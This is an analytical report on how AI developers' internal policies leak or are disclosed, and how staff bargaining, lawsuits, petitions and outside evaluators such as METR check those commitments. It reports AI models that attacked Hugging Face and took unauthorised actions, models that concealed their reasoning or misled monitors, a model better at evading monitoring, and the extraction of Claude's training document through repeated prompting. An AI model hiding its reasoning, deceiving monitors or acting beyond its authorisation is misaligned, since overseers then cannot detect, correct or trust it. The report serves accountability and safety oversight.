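OpenAI had a reasonable argument for a high threshold. Many people write violent fiction or describe angry fantasies to a chatbot, and a visit from armed police can be dangerous. To judge whether the old threshold was too high, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had reviewed and how many of their owners later hurt someone. OpenAI has not published those numbers or the full criteria.

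### The guidance inside Claude

In 2023, Anthropic published a short set of principles for Claude, which it called a constitution. By late 2025, it was training its models on a much longer text that outsiders had not seen. Soon after the company released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, a user named Richard Weiss noticed the model referring to a document about its character. He gave many copies of the model the same opening words, reduced the randomness of their answers, and kept the continuations that most of them agreed on. Close agreement would suggest that the model had memorised the passage, since invented text tends to differ between runs.

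The text he published at the end of November was roughly 10,000 words long. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that such a text is accurate, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake. But within days Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a real document of this kind. She said the extracted versions weren't always accurate but mostly followed the original closely, and that Anthropic had already intended to release the document.

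Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, about eight weeks after Weiss's extraction. It was roughly twice as long as the text he extracted and kept many of the same ideas, including a few things that Claude must never do regardless of instructions. The extraction may have brought the date forward, but there is no sign that it changed Anthropic's mind about publishing. The company also said that the constitution applies to its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and any guidance it uses for those is still internal.

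### Old promises in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI revealed private assurances from the company's first years, and OpenAI published some of the evidence itself. In March 2024, days after Musk first sued, it released an email from January 2016 in which Ilya Sutskever told the other founders that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but did not oblige them to share their science. He expected them to share less as they got closer to building powerful systems. Musk replied "Yup". People who admired OpenAI at the time for promising to publish its research could not have known that its founders understood the promise this way.

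The emails Musk filed later that year concerned a more specific promise. In September 2017 he told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying with it as a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In private notes from November 2017, which became public in January 2026, another founder, Greg Brockman, wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they turned it into a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie".

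OpenAI objected that Musk had quoted the notes out of context, and that he had accepted the need for a for-profit company himself and wanted to control it. The notes are authentic, but they record only Brockman's thinking about a decision the founders had not yet made. They are good evidence that he distinguished enthusiasm from commitment, but much weaker evidence of what the group promised. Altman's reply does not settle that question either, since a person can be enthusiastic about a structure and give it up two years later.

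### How the companies responded

The table leaves out the lawsuit, which concerned old assurances rather than a policy that OpenAI could still change.

| Unpublished text | Became public | What the company did | How soon | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms | 17 May 2024 | Withdrew the threat to equity and released most former staff | 6 days | A statement, but not the new paperwork |
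| Anthropic's severance terms | 30 June 2024 | Said it was removing them and would not enforce them over safety concerns | Within days | A comment on a discussion site |
| Meta's chatbot standards | 14 August 2025 | Deleted the passages on romance with children and kept others | Before the report appeared | Confirmation of the deletion, but not the new text |
| Claude's guidance | Late November 2025 | Confirmed it and released a longer version | About 8 weeks | The full text |
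| OpenAI's criteria for telling the police | 20 February 2026 | Defended its decision, then described looser criteria | 6 days | A letter about the changes, but not the full criteria |
| DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism | 21 October 2026 | Said it would not enforce the ban on leavers and dropped it for new hires | 9 to 13 days | A statement; old contracts unchanged |
| DeepMind's reported rule on extinction risk | No text has appeared | No known response | – | Nothing |

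Anthropic's constitution is the only case in which the company published a complete replacement. In the other cases, the company described the change but kept the new text internal, so outsiders often know a company's former rule better than its current one.

The companies moved quickly, but most of these changes involved little sacrifice. OpenAI said it had never used its power to take back equity, so it lost little by giving the power up, and Meta's deletions did not delay a product. Looser criteria for telling the police do take up reviewers' time and reduce users' privacy. No company in the table had to postpone a model or hand over computing power. OpenAI made no such concession over its 20% compute promise, which would have been expensive to honour.

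It is also hard to know how many of these changes public disclosure caused. Altman said his team had already been correcting the exit paperwork for about a month. Anthropic dated its own changes to before Habryka's post and had planned to release Claude's guidance anyway. These claims may be true, but outsiders could not have seen the changes, because neither the original texts nor the corrections were public. The clearest evidence that public disclosure had an effect comes from DeepMind. Kirsch said that he raised the lifetime clause through a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and nothing changed. Google made its first concession within nine days after he and Liguori went public.

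### The policies that never came out

These cases are not a fair sample of what AI developers tell their staff, and nobody can count the internal policies that were never disclosed. A policy usually becomes public because someone with access to it was upset enough to take a risk and a journalist thought it would interest readers, so a dull rule that everyone follows is unlikely to come out.

If embarrassing policies are more likely to leak than others, the leaked policies can give a misleading picture of the whole. Suppose developers have 1,000 internal policies, 100 of them embarrassing. If 10% of the embarrassing policies leak and 1% of the others do, the public sees 10 embarrassing policies and 9 ordinary ones. A reader might conclude that more than half of all internal policies are embarrassing, when only a tenth are.

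Secrecy agreements bias the sample in the opposite direction, because companies that frighten their staff more effectively have fewer leaks. OpenAI's exit terms stayed out of the press for years partly because people who signed them promised not to mention them. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of several developers complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves (Insurance Business, *Experts warn of 'human extinction' if risks of AI ignored*). They also wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about "the adequacy of their protective measures" (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). If the employees were right, some of the worst policies may be ones that nobody outside the companies has seen.

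Few of the texts in the table are protective commitments. The exit terms were threats, DeepMind's clause restricted its staff, and the passages in Meta's standards that caused the outcry were permissions. OpenAI's criteria for contacting the police did protect the public, but they attracted attention because they had led the company not to act. The guidance for Claude contains firm limits on the model's conduct, and it became public through a technique that did not depend on a disgruntled employee.

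Protective commitments probably leak less. Staff who approve of a rule have little reason to risk their jobs by exposing it, and a company testing its model as planned is not very newsworthy. A company that wants credit for a good rule can also publish it. When protective rules reach the press, it is often because someone says the company broke them, as with the joint safety board that Microsoft reportedly bypassed in India. Meta's revised guidelines on children are a partial exception, but reporters were looking for them only because of the earlier scandal.

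## How disclosure changes bargaining between staff and leadership

People inside a company have often argued about an internal rule for months before it reaches the press. For example, a researcher might want to make a test compulsory, or an engineer might want the company to turn down a contract, and leadership decides how much to concede. Both sides know the argument may become public, which affects what each asks for and offers.

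### What each side can do

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Leaders have more reason to listen to a critic who might leave, so the possibility of exit strengthens voice. But actual departures weaken voice, because the people who care most tend to leave early, and they would have been the most persistent critics. Loyalty keeps some of them longer, which gives voice more time to work.

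OpenAI lost such a critic in the autumn of 2026, when David Robinson resigned. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In a resignation essay quoted by Mowshowitz, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly called the core of this criticism correct. Robinson's exit drew attention to the problem, but he can't press the point from inside when OpenAI writes its next safety report.

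| Move | What it can achieve | What it costs the side that makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff object in private | Leaders can give way without embarrassment | Little, but leaders can ignore it |
| Staff organise | Leaders learn that many people share the grievance | Time, and the organisers become easy to identify |
| Staff resign | The company loses their skills | Their pay and their influence inside |
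| Staff disclose | Customers, journalists and legislators can join in | Possibly their jobs, and a lawsuit |
| Leaders concede | Staff stay and stop complaining | The concession, and perhaps further demands |
| Leaders delay | The decision may be final before staff get an answer | Some goodwill |
| Leaders restrict information | Fewer leaks | Useful objections arrive too late or not at all |
| Leaders dismiss a critic | The critic is gone and others are more cautious | The critic's skills, and bad publicity |

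AI researchers have more bargaining power than most employees because companies compete hard to hire them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that criticism of AI companies has worked partly because the companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys". He was calling for more such criticism and gave no figures, but the fear is plausible given how much the companies spend on recruitment.

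Hirschman also worried about critics who never leave. Writing about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War in private, he noted that a government can give such a person a recognised role as the one who always objects. Colleagues can then discount the objections, because they know in advance what the dissenter will say and that no resignation will follow.

### Threatening to disclose

Staff can gain more by threatening to disclose something than by disclosing it. Suppose some researchers have a memo showing that leadership waived a safety test, and they want the test restored. Publishing the memo would do the company 50 units of harm through lost customers and political trouble, while restoring the test would do 30 units of harm through delays. If leadership is certain that the researchers will publish unless it restores the test, the company is 20 units better off restoring it.

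Once the memo is public, the company has already suffered the damage, so leadership will restore the test only if doing so repairs more than 30 of it. If it would repair only 20, leadership will refuse a request it would have granted before publication. This may be why companies mostly made inexpensive changes after their policies leaked, since delaying a model is an expensive response to a story that is already out.

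Leadership also has to believe the threat. If it sees only a 50% chance that the researchers will publish, the expected damage is 25, less than the 30 it would lose by giving way, so it refuses. It must also believe that giving way will prevent publication. If 200 people have the memo, the researchers cannot promise that none of the others will leak it. Suppose the chance of publication is 80% if leadership refuses and 40% if it gives way. Giving way then reduces the expected damage by only 20, from 40 to 20, so leadership still refuses. Letting many people see a company's records therefore makes it harder to strike a bargain over silence, although it also makes breaches easier to detect.

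An employee who openly threatens to leak an internal commitment shows the company whom to watch. If leadership still refuses the employee's demands, the employee may lose their job by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. Most such threats are therefore probably unspoken, and leaders know that angry staff are more likely to leak.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat, but only if the other side knows about it. Suppose a union's members publicly vote to strike unless they get a certain wage. Their negotiator can truthfully tell the employer that a lower offer will lead to a strike. If they vote in secret and the employer never hears about it, they gain nothing from the vote and may end up in a strike neither side wanted.

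An internal-only commitment is weaker than a published one when a company negotiates with outsiders. A developer that has published a ban on weapons work can tell a defence ministry that it would lose staff and damage its reputation by breaking the ban. If the ban is unpublished, the ministry has to take the company's word that it exists, and knows that leadership could drop it quietly. An unpublished ban may still help staff in an argument with their own leaders, as long as they have read it.

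A leak can hurt the people it seems to help. Suppose six of the twenty people planning a new model object to its design, and details of the design then appear in the press. Leadership will suspect the six because they had the clearest motive, even if someone else spoke to the reporter. It may cut the group to eight and leave out all the objectors, so the next design meets no opposition until it is nearly finished. Managers who privately agreed with the six may also keep quiet, since agreeing now looks like giving in to a leaker.

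Leaks seem to work best while a decision is still open and a change would repair much of the damage. After Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October 2026, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. According to Wiblin, it offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether kill switches exist, but not halt a model themselves. He also complained that Anthropic had promoted the draft privately, which made it hard even for insiders to object. The leak let them object before any vote in Congress, and the company could change the draft without delaying a product.

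### Private warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring did so only in private, without result. DT Next, which also carries the New York Times report on the warnings, adds that two employees described months of similar complaints. Staff had also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The two said leadership brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly each time.

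Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Drew Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesperson, said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

Before July 2026, a threat to publish these emailed warnings would probably have achieved little, because few outsiders would have cared that some tests lacked monitoring. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, publishing them could seriously damage the company, but it was too late for better monitoring to prevent the attack. Safety warnings often give staff most of their bargaining power only after the danger they describe has come true.

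The emails became public around the end of September. By then OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so the disclosure did not cause either decision. According to DT Next, OpenAI held back the model because of security concerns raised by its own researchers. Private objections had apparently become much more effective within a few months, most likely because leaders had seen what could happen if they ignored them.

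OpenAI later produced some evidence that the employees were right to ask for better monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that when the company ran its new monitors on a replay of the events, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built those monitors after it knew what had happened, so the replay was an easier test than the real attack would have been.

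Disclosure did let outsiders ask more of OpenAI. The company had replied on 31 August to a letter from Representative Greg Casar. On 29 October, he and other House Democrats complained that the reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings, an omission they could not have noticed without the leaked emails. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times. Written warnings from OpenAI's own staff would help him prove that the attack was foreseeable. No reprisal against the two employees has come to light, though the newspaper did not name them.

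Outside security researchers had an easier time. Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Such researchers customarily give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. The company knows the deadline, the public is safer if the researchers wait, and nobody treats them as disloyal for setting it. Employees who report a danger have no comparable custom. A developer could create one by promising to send the board any safety warning left unanswered after, say, 30 days.

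### Google's contract with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI developers to accept "all lawful use" of their models, which would have left them unable to rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his attempt to get Google to refuse too.

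Turner's plan centered on a threat to resign. By his own account, he expected Google to tolerate losing a hundred ordinary engineers, but not Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who helped lead the Gemini project. Dean had publicly pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner thought this already committed Dean to leaving if Google signed. Turner thought a threat by several senior people would be weaker, because Google could offer a few of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest would then doubt one another.

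About 250 colleagues signed an internal petition asking Dean to act. The New York Times learned of it, though Turner says he never spoke to reporters during the campaign. In March, Dean and other Google researchers publicly signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. The newspaper then reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of the brief. They also remembered Project Maven, a contract for analysing drone footage that Google had abandoned in 2018. About 4,000 employees had signed a petition against the contract, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

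The officials could see that Google's staff might force the company to back out, which made it a less attractive supplier. This is the best evidence in the case that disclosure affected the negotiations. But a customer that fears its supplier will back out may also demand stricter terms, such as a contract that gives the supplier no say over how the product is used.

Turner had meanwhile written 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules, including his review body. He sent them to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed them to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed the proposal, but the senior staff never replied. Turner recalls the reviewers telling him to expect an answer in months, but Google signed the deal within weeks. Nobody had to reject the proposal or explain what was wrong with it. Senior managers had also kept assuring him that Google would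 not accept such a deal. They may have believed this, but their assurances gave anyone who trusted them a reason not to organise.

On 27 April more than 600 employees publicly asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down all classified military work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed under their own names. Google signed the contract a few hours later. By then the terms were presumably almost final, so the result does not show what the same letter would have achieved in February. The demand also left leadership no room to compromise. Turner signed the letter, although he would have allowed some classified work.

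The contract is not public, so outsiders know its terms only through press reports. According to IBTimes UK, it allows "any lawful government purpose" and bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Turner says the restrictions use the words "should not" and do not bind the Pentagon. If these accounts are right, staff won at most a statement of intent, and it may have come from Google's lawyers rather than staff pressure.

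Google said publicly that the deal amended an existing contract. Hassabis had co-signed the 2025 announcement that removed the weapons ban from Google's AI principles, citing global competition for AI leadership. He later said that the principles had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the text. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned that October, told Bloomberg in the spring that the company had responded to employees' concerns by encouraging them to trust leadership.

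Hassabis has made a more thoughtful case for that trust. Turner recounts that Hassabis told his biographer he had once wanted guarantees that did not depend on trusting anyone, but came to think it more useful to take part in decisions when safety questions arose. Turner replies that his participation produced no binding terms. Outsiders cannot tell what Hassabis may have kept out of the contract, but Hirschman's worry about the dependable dissenter applies, because leaders who expect an objector to stay have little reason to make concessions to win their agreement.

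Turner also guesses that Dean never threatened to quit, because a threat would have led Google to obtain at least some binding restrictions. That does not follow, since Google could have refused Dean, or the Pentagon could have refused Google. Dean left the company that summer, and nothing public links his departure to the contract.

Turner left on 9 June. He argues that when people sign a pledge and then stay while their company does what they pledged not to support, every later pledge becomes less believable. His argument adds a condition to Schelling's point that the other side must be able to see a commitment. The other side must also expect the person who made it to accept the personal loss that keeping it may bring. Dean's pledge had been public for eight years, but nobody had tested it.

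Google restricted information by never announcing the contract to staff. Turner learned of it at 11.45 p.m. from a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Leadership may have kept quiet because of the protests, or because the contract covered secret work. Staff pressure stopped Maven in 2018 but not this deal, probably in part because Google had since seen, from the treatment of Anthropic, what the government might do to a company that refused.

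### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some of the employees whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026 had been seeking an agreement among companies that would have touched on a closely guarded secret. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can check those steps for signs of deception or sabotage. A developer could lose the ability to do this by building models that do more of their thinking in an internal form that nobody can read. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper on preserving this ability, with Jasmine Wang as a co-author.

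Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

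A promise to give up a more powerful design has the weakness that Schelling described, because a company that makes it will want to check that its rivals have given up the design too, and the rivals do not publish their designs. Staff who want such an agreement between companies therefore have to talk to outsiders about a subject their employer does not want discussed.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", although he also worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described the model as better at avoiding monitoring.

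Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set messages in those chats to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

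The two sides describe the reasons differently.

| Person | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels, and use of disappearing messages | Talking to the evaluator METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
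| Balesni | Use of disappearing messages | He removed sensitive details before sharing material | The same |
| Wang | Repeated access to an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

Korbak's remark about METR comes from the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI says that all three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told CBS News that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes it alleging a "pattern of misconduct". It has not published the details. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone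 outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person, yet the meetings took place at the same time. But an investigation of one leak can turn up separate violations by different people, and a company can have legal reasons not to publish what it found. Balesni himself said he hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people. Outsiders would need the investigation's findings and the policies as they stood in September to judge whether the reasons were a pretext.

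On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its researchers continue talking to other safety organisations. They also asked for clear written rules on how staff may work with outsiders.

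OpenAI replied that it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, according to Mowshowitz. It publicly accepted that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to preserving monitoring. He points out that OpenAI would have said it agreed whether or not it meant it, and he considers clear rules on outside contacts an important early test. Public agreement makes a later refusal more awkward, but OpenAI didn't set a deadline or define an acceptable design.

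Korbak said that people still at OpenAI had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would not dare to tell auditors what was going on. This testimony comes from people with a grievance, and nobody has surveyed the staff. But not knowing which contacts broke the rules is enough to make employees more careful, even if they don't believe OpenAI dismissed the three for their views. A vague rule about outside contacts deters more speech than its author may intend, because cautious people also avoid contacts that the rule might allow.

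The report in The Information appears to have caused the investigation, which led to the dismissal within weeks of three of the best-known supporters of readable reasoning. If the source, whoever it was, wanted to help them, the leak backfired, though it did make more people aware of the danger they had described. The dismissals also led 20 House Democrats to ask Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. According to Constantin, they gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

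### Signing openly and speaking anonymously

Staff can reduce their individual risk by speaking together or anonymously. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that asked the US government to support an international way to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of the month. Wang, who signed it, later put the number at almost 1,400 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading developers.

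A manager can single out one critic much more easily than a tenth of the workforce. Signing the petition also broke no confidentiality agreement, because it revealed opinions rather than documents. But it asked very little of the companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which would make it little threat to OpenAI. Companies could support the petition without slowing down, because it called on governments to act and no company wanted to stop alone.

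Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the petition. Both companies were then investigating models that had taken unauthorised actions, which would have been enough reason to pause. The petition may still have made a pause easier to announce, since leaders knew that many of their researchers would welcome it.

One resignation seems to have moved leaders further. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him while still working there. Within days Amodei and Altman had endorsed the idea of pacing development. Coxon had shown that he would give up his job over the issue, which a signature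 does not show. But he also resigned soon after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, so the timing may have mattered as much as his willingness to quit.

On 24 November Axios published a report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, many of them worried about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some sources wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought technical work could still solve the problem, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that several employees said executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks.

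OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that an unreleased model could still be dangerous, and that it might delay or limit its own work despite the expense. It had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. These are real sacrifices if the companies described them accurately, but outsiders have not seen OpenAI's requirements or learned how long Anthropic's delay lasted.

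The report probably did not cause these measures. OpenAI had described several of them on 18 November, six days earlier, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. They included pauses in training, the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra until it met internal safety standards, and a system called Control Room that lets staff watch and stop what models are doing on the company's computers. Some influence is possible, because reporters often ask a company for comment before publishing an investigation. No new restrictions on staff have become public since the report, but a company would have little reason to announce them.

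The anonymous sources were safer than Balesni, Korbak and Wang, but anonymity weakened their bargaining position. Leaders could not negotiate with people they could not identify, and could not tell whether two dozen sources spoke for hundreds of colleagues or only for themselves. Readers could not check the claims, because the models were not available outside the companies. None of the sources could credibly threaten to resign without giving up their anonymity.

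Casar said the American people deserved to hear from these employees directly. A subpoena, which legally compels someone to testify, could make that less risky for them. An employee who answers a subpoena usually has a better defence against a claim of breaking a confidentiality agreement than one who volunteers the same facts to a reporter. The New York City Council has already subpoenaed Turner, who says he then revealed more about his campaign at Google.

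## How outsiders can check commitments they cannot publish

To learn whether a company routinely keeps its rules, outsiders can compare its promises with what it publishes about its own conduct, or they can rely on somebody who has seen the internal records. A subpoena can reveal what one employee remembers, but it rarely shows whether the company follows its rules routinely.

### What public documents reveal

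In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Sixteen companies eventually signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence published by each company by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had met the indicator, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on about 76% of them. They attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

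The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and none met all three indicators. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only the lower one matches the individual scores it reports.

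A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them.

A score of zero is stronger evidence that a company does not comply when a larger share of compliant companies disclose their compliance. Suppose 60 of 100 companies have a programme for detecting insider threats, and 30% of those 60 say so in public. The other 42 score zero, along with the 40 companies that have no programme, so slightly more than half of the zeros go to companies that comply. If 90% of the 60 said so, only 6 of the 46 zeros would go to companies that comply.

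Security is probably closer to the first case, because a company has good reason to keep quiet about its defences. Rewards for outsiders who find flaws are closer to the second, because outsiders need to know about a reward before they will try to claim it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment too, which Wang and colleagues found especially surprising.

A high score can also mislead. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partnered with two organisations that fight child sexual exploitation. The following August, its leaked chatbot standards revealed that it had allowed romantic conversations with children. Researchers who counted only what Meta chose to publish could not have known about those standards.

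Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed what companies promise rather than evidence that they comply. They used 65 weighted criteria to compare twelve safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score up to 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The median overall score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

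A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another. But the researchers chose a deliberately ambitious benchmark, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the third-placed framework, from the technology company G42.

These scores are ambiguous in much the same way. Google DeepMind scored a point below Meta, partly because its framework contains phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", but an internal manual might set a firm rule on the same subject. A company can also score well for a detailed framework that it ignores. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a new model, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without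 independent auditing.

### How an evaluator would check test X

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a developer obeys an internal rule that nobody may use a new model before it passes test X. The evaluator would read the rule, choose some decisions staff made under it, compare them with the test records and the log of exceptions, interview the people involved, and publish a finding. The company can influence each step without falsifying anything.

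A developer can give an outside reviewer the rule but withhold the manual that defines what counts as passing. METR has had fairly generous access to documents at Anthropic. To review the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's own internal review of it, sent written questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see.

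The choice of decisions to examine matters just as much. Suppose staff made 200 decisions under the rule in a year and broke it in 10 of them. An evaluator who checks 20 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one breach, and one who checks 60 has a 97% chance. If there was only one breach, the chances drop to 10% and 30%. These figures don't apply if the company picks the sample or if breaches are missing from the list it supplies.

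In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 7 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

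Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that the investigators planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but if they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from worse evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous, and point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

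Interviews can explain what the records leave out, such as why a team skipped a test. They work only if staff can talk without a manager in the room. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Even in private, some employees will hesitate to talk, especially at OpenAI, where the October dismissals left staff unsure which outside contacts were safe.

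Outside checks also need funding. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Philanthropy has so far funded the work instead. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. Few other evaluators could raise that much. A commercial auditor normally charges the company it examines and may want that company to hire it again.

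The last steps are to reach a verdict and publish it. If the rule's wording can be read in more than one way, the evaluator should explain in the published finding how they read it, because readers who cannot see the rule would not otherwise know that it needed interpretation.

### The argument over publication rights

In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two unnamed people told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.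 OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and would let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Two proposals were to have employees watch embedded teams as they worked and to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators can also lose secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks don't justify company control over an evaluator's conclusions, which can usually be worded without revealing how a model works, although this is difficult when the secret is also the evidence of danger.

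### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR said its report would describe the limits of its access. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

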